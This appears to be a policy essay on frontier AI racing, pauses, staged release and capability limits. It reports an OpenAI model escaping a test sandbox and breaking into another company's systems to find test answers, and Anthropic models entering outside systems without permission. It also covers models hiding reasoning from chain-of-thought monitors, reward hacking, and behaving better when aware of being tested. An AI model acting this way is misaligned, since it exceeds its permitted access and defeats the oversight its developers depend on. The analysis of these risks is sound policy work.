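Here β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly rates at which the technology lead and the lead in use would fade on their own. If both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04, so it is enough for β and ρ to each exceed 0.2. A developer can therefore keep its lead even though the technology lead and the lead in use would each disappear without the other.

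Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. If investment responds quickly, the results after 20 years are:

| Leader's head start | Lead fades | Lead lasts, gap below 100-fold | Leader's income at least 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

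A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded, which depended on the feedback loops. In the middle group, the leader earned on average only about 30 percent more than the follower.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the values Sytsma assumed. He drew the strength of the research loop evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and a technology lead reinforces itself at any value above zero, so about five-eighths of the simulations had a self-reinforcing lead by assumption. Such a lead was present in 96 percent of the cases that reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware drove nearly all of the rest. The loop between use and learning drove only two simulations out of 2,024, mostly because growing use soon ran into a shortage of hardware. In this model, commercial feedback alone can make a lead permanent, but it rarely makes the gap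 extreme.

Commercial leads were also easier to reverse. Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to hardware and slow its research once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version of this response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without a self-reinforcing research lead, but in only 12 percent of those with one.

The model concerns whole economies in which AI can replace all human labour, and it assumes that developers keep control of their systems. Companies should find a lead harder to keep than economies would, since rivals can hire their staff, buy the same chips and copy their models' answers. Commercial leads have been short so far. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted about four months, and by one measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in business spending had disappeared by September. If leads keep fading this quickly,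 a short head start is worth less than the code reds imply. Automated research could change that, because this feedback loop produced most of Sytsma's extreme results.

### The case against racing

Governments use a version of the same reasoning when they urge their companies to hurry. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the argument for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would let one country dominate the others, that a country's security depends on who gets that power, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that AGI's benefits should come early and that safety researchers need advanced models to study. On this view the choice is a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

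Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They argue that racing raises the risk of several catastrophes that would also endanger the winner, including loss of control over AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and a preventive war started by a country that fears losing. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest, and point out that when one country decides to race, its rivals become more likely to race too. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but consider such certainty implausible. Their case therefore depends heavily on whether countries can reassure each other, for instance by checking that all sides are keeping an agreement to slow down.

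*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a pause would serve a country's own interests. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and measures the harm of a catastrophe, C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. In a simplified example, two equal countries each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both pause, a country that races alone always wins, and the loser gets nothing. Pausing together is worth 0.5 to each. Racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 when C is above 2.33. Above that value, neither country gains by breaking a joint pause, but each would still race if it expected the other to.

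In the full model, a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage or when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. A pause is hardest to sustain when the rivals are almost level, as the leading American developers now are. When the gap is large, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

The case for a joint pause looks weaker for companies than for countries. A company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. If the prize for leadership is worth more than the existing business, C is below 1 for the shareholders, well short of the 2.33 needed for a joint pause to hold. A pause could still be worthwhile for a government that counted the losses of all its citizens.

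## Releasing capabilities gradually, and holding some back

A developer that refuses to pause can still advance gradually through staged release, putting each stronger system into public use before moving on to the next so that society adapts along the way. OpenAI first tried this with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. Fearing misuse, it published the smallest version first and held back the full one until November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In February 2023 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to AGI, arguing that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, and that developers would learn most by using successively stronger systems in the real world.

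### Why weaker systems should come first

Staged release is possible only if there are useful systems between today's AI and AGI. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known reason to expect them. He argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would still be extraordinarily useful, so it would already have transformed the world when AGI arrived.

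Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quantifies this prediction. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8 percent growth a year. Christiano expects it to double within four years (19 percent a year) before it doubles within one year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the useful stage in between could be very short. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have far more than three times the technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and habit to keep AI out of much of the economy until late, so economic growth would give little warning.

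So far each of them has been partly right. Weaker systems did come first, and customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic more than $100 billion a year for them. But that is less than 0.1 percent of world output, which is growing much more slowly than 19 percent a year.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds an argument for starting early. Its central claim is that time during the takeoff, when AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it, is more valuable than time beforehand, because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves. Starting early may also slow the takeoff, because if AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, the first laboratory to resume could advance several steps at once.

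Christiano's argument is about what developers will build, and a developer can build a slightly worse AGI without releasing it. The case for releasing it needs three more premises: that the products on sale resemble the next systems closely enough to teach people something about them, that people learn those lessons and act on them before the next step, and that releasing a product doesn't bring the next step forward by more time than the release gains.

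### Whether products resemble the systems that follow

Some faults carry over from one model to the next. Public use exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and any assistant trained on its users' approval could develop the same fault. But some methods of control stop working as models improve. Developers watch for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their pretraining gets better, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning showed when told to. A developer that had tested its monitor only on an older model could therefore trust it too much on a newer one.

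The most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before the public had the models. In July, an OpenAI research model got out of an isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems while looking for the answers to its test. According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic's prospectus describes four of the company's models entering outside systems without permission during exercises that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An outside contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight or coordinated with each other. Google and Meta have also reported models doing unexpected or forbidden things in tests, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026).

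Customers' experience with earlier products did not prevent these incidents, probably because few customers leave an agent to work alone for a day on a security exercise with its safeguards turned down. Even so, the incidents support the broader idea of moving in steps, since they gave a warning while the damage was still limited. The developers got that warning from unreleased systems, so it supports testing each model carefully inside the company as well as selling it.

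### Whether the lessons arrive in time

According to 爱范儿's account of TIME's reporting, OpenAI already had a tool that could have raised the alarm during the July incident by monitoring the model's chain of thought, but had not switched it on because it underestimated the model. Within weeks, the company froze or slowed some projects to strengthen its monitoring. Soon afterwards, researchers noticed warning signs in a large, unannounced training run that might have produced a big jump in ability, and OpenAI paused it until better safeguards were in place. OpenAI had first described the July incident as a security flaw, but Altman later called it a failure of alignment, meaning that OpenAI had not trained the model to behave as intended.

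When developers hold back their best models, governments and the public learn more slowly and have less to learn from. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, instead of putting it on general sale. In December it published figures for three more models that it has not released. The table compares these three with models on sale, using pretraining loss (lower is better) and Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index (higher is better).

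| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, on sale | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1, on sale | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5, on sale | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2, on sale since November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In September Anthropic had a model that scored higher than the best one it sold in November, so the public was at least two months behind. Some of that lag is normal, because a company has to test a finished model and build a product around it. But the gap in November was 6.9 points, larger than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

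People who judge progress by the products on sale may therefore miss a change of pace. METR, a non-profit, had scores for unreleased models when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

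METR's report also shows how hard it is to inform the public by other means. Anthropic blacked out much of it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

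Selling a product also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* questions how people would respond even if a weaker system accurately predicted the behaviour of a stronger one. Seeing AI outperform them in many fields might make people more careful, or they might simply let it make the decisions.

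Holding models back also has a drawback, since a model that can find security flaws can help people repair them. OpenAI cites Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders. The argument for limited access, as with Mythos Preview, is that defenders get the model before attackers do. This approach works only if the organisations that most need the repairs have access.

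### Whether a release speeds up the race

ChatGPT's release pushed Google to move faster, and Anthropic once seemed to want to avoid having that effect. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the model's 2024 release, reports that Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early Anthropic investor, the impression that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment and has since led the frontier with several launches.

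In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now defends being ahead, writing that it "accelerates the field" but also gives Anthropic more power to improve its competitors' conduct, which he calls a race to the top. He says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Hiring can spread only practices that job candidates notice and care about, and the evidence that it does so is Amodei's own account.

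The effect on followers is easier to estimate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Training on American models' answers is only part of this advantage. Followers also know which methods have already worked, can buy similar training exercises, and can hire people who have seen the methods used.

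If American laboratories held every new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap between American and Chinese models to stay about the same or even widen. Customers can compare only the models on sale, so Chinese products might look almost level to them for a while. American developers would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. The delay would not slow research inside the American laboratories, so the public would have less time with each system before a much stronger one existed.

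Restricting the laboratories' computing power would slow the research itself, by less than one might think. Ability rises with the logarithm of compute. If effective compute grows about twentyfold a year, as current rates imply, then halving the compute in a training run costs

ln 2 / ln 20 ≈ 0.23 years

or about 12 weeks. A permanent cut would cost more, because it would also slow the experiments that produce better methods.

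The third premise is therefore false for followers, and doubtful for leaders, whose sales buy more compute and whose launches prompt rivals to respond. The argument for starting early allows for reaching the takeoff somewhat sooner, but it also implies that time is most valuable during the takeoff. If METR is right that AI is already doing much to double the pace of Anthropic's progress, the argument is now a reason to slow down.

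### Delays that cost money

Developers have given up some revenue for safety. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". More recently, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He attributes the delay to a higher standard for alignment and for protecting the model's weights, and says no incident prompted it. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

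By a rough estimate, Anthropic could afford the delay. If the new model would have raised its sales by a tenth and reaches customers six weeks late, the company would lose about $800 million at its third-quarter sales rate, a little over 1 percent of a year's revenue. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a competitor during the delay and stayed there.

Outsiders cannot check the original date. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's documents are the only evidence of both the plan and the delay, and that the company kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. But Anthropic had already listed the delay as a risk to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble, so a planned date probably did change. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. The rise is hard to interpret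 because an index provider was adding the company to its funds' benchmarks that day, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", for which it gives no figure. 爱范儿 reports a suspicion from the TIME article that restraint can itself be a competitive tactic, since OpenAI's pause put pressure on Anthropic to slow down while it was preparing to sell shares.

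Anthropic and OpenAI have both been reluctant to slow down alone. Kaplan told TIME there was no point in Anthropic holding back by itself while its competitors went at full speed. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's delay goes slightly further than that position. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

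### Proposals for a limit

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on such standards. The first principle in their essay is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, which can rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing a limit. They argue that the first limit should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what the models do. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

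The essay prefers to measure ability by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

On OpenAI's own code, the loss fell from about 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. If those figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.47 for GPT-4o to 2.08 for the unreleased model. A perplexity of 2, or a loss of 0.69, means a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

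Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this measure a week earlier. It covers a wide range of abilities in one number, does not reach a maximum score as benchmarks do, and is available before the later stages of training, where some of the risk arises. He also named four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Results are hard to compare between companies, they do not show which dangerous capabilities a model has, they miss progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude to 0.225, on a different scale from OpenAI's, so an agreement could not simply name a number. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens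 may have distorted the company's trend.

Kaplan answered on 4 December that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. The most basic is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. 机器之心 reports that METR found something similar in this year's data. OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, but its capability scores have not sped up nearly as much.

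Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change the last part of pretraining, or train towards a slightly different objective, and recover the ability later. Customers never see the loss, so they would not mind. Larsen and colleagues make the same point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have terrible perplexity on ordinary English. Hiding ability on a broad test of finished models is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

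He also fears that a limit would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with far more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in scoring any one of them can teach a model to cheat. He cites an automated audit of four recent models, where a lower score means less misconduct. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better as a result.

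OpenAI has the opposite worry, because models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning that no monitor can read. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the AI models that act as monitors to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. IT之家 lists the measures Kaplan would use instead: capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning. Using a capability score does not obviously favour Anthropic. Its internal November model has the highest score either company has published, so a limit based on that score might stop Anthropic first.

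Larsen and colleagues judge that a simple limit on perplexity, lasting at least a few months, would be good but not as good as other ways of slowing down. Enforcement is a larger problem. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law, which could carry penalties, unlike the voluntary White House Accord. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he writes, as quoted in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

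### What limits would mean for products on sale

Neither proposal would take existing products off the market. If developers agreed to a perplexity limit at the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could keep selling Astra and improving it through reinforcement learning, but would have to satisfy the agreed safeguards before pretraining a model beyond that level. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, since OpenAI gained 22 points on the capability index between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. By comparison, the gap between Fable 5 and Anthropic's strongest internal model is only about 16 points.

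Kaplan's measures would affect more of a company's business, because an ordinary product update could raise the product's score past the limit. The people setting the limit would also have to choose a software harness for the tests. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a good harness can raise a score a great deal, so a customer with a better one could get more out of a model than its official score suggests.

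Amodei's plan, as reported in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would have a government agency or a licensed auditor test the most capable models. Authorities could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not for research that makes future models stronger.

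A developer could presumably sell a model during the wait if the model passed the other tests. Competitors could then buy access and use it for their own research while its developer could not. This hardly matters with a 14-day wait, because developers seldom release a model so soon after finishing it. But a 90-day wait could easily outlast the preparation for a release, so the law would also have to restrict what customers do with the model, or give the developer a reason not to sell it until the wait was over.
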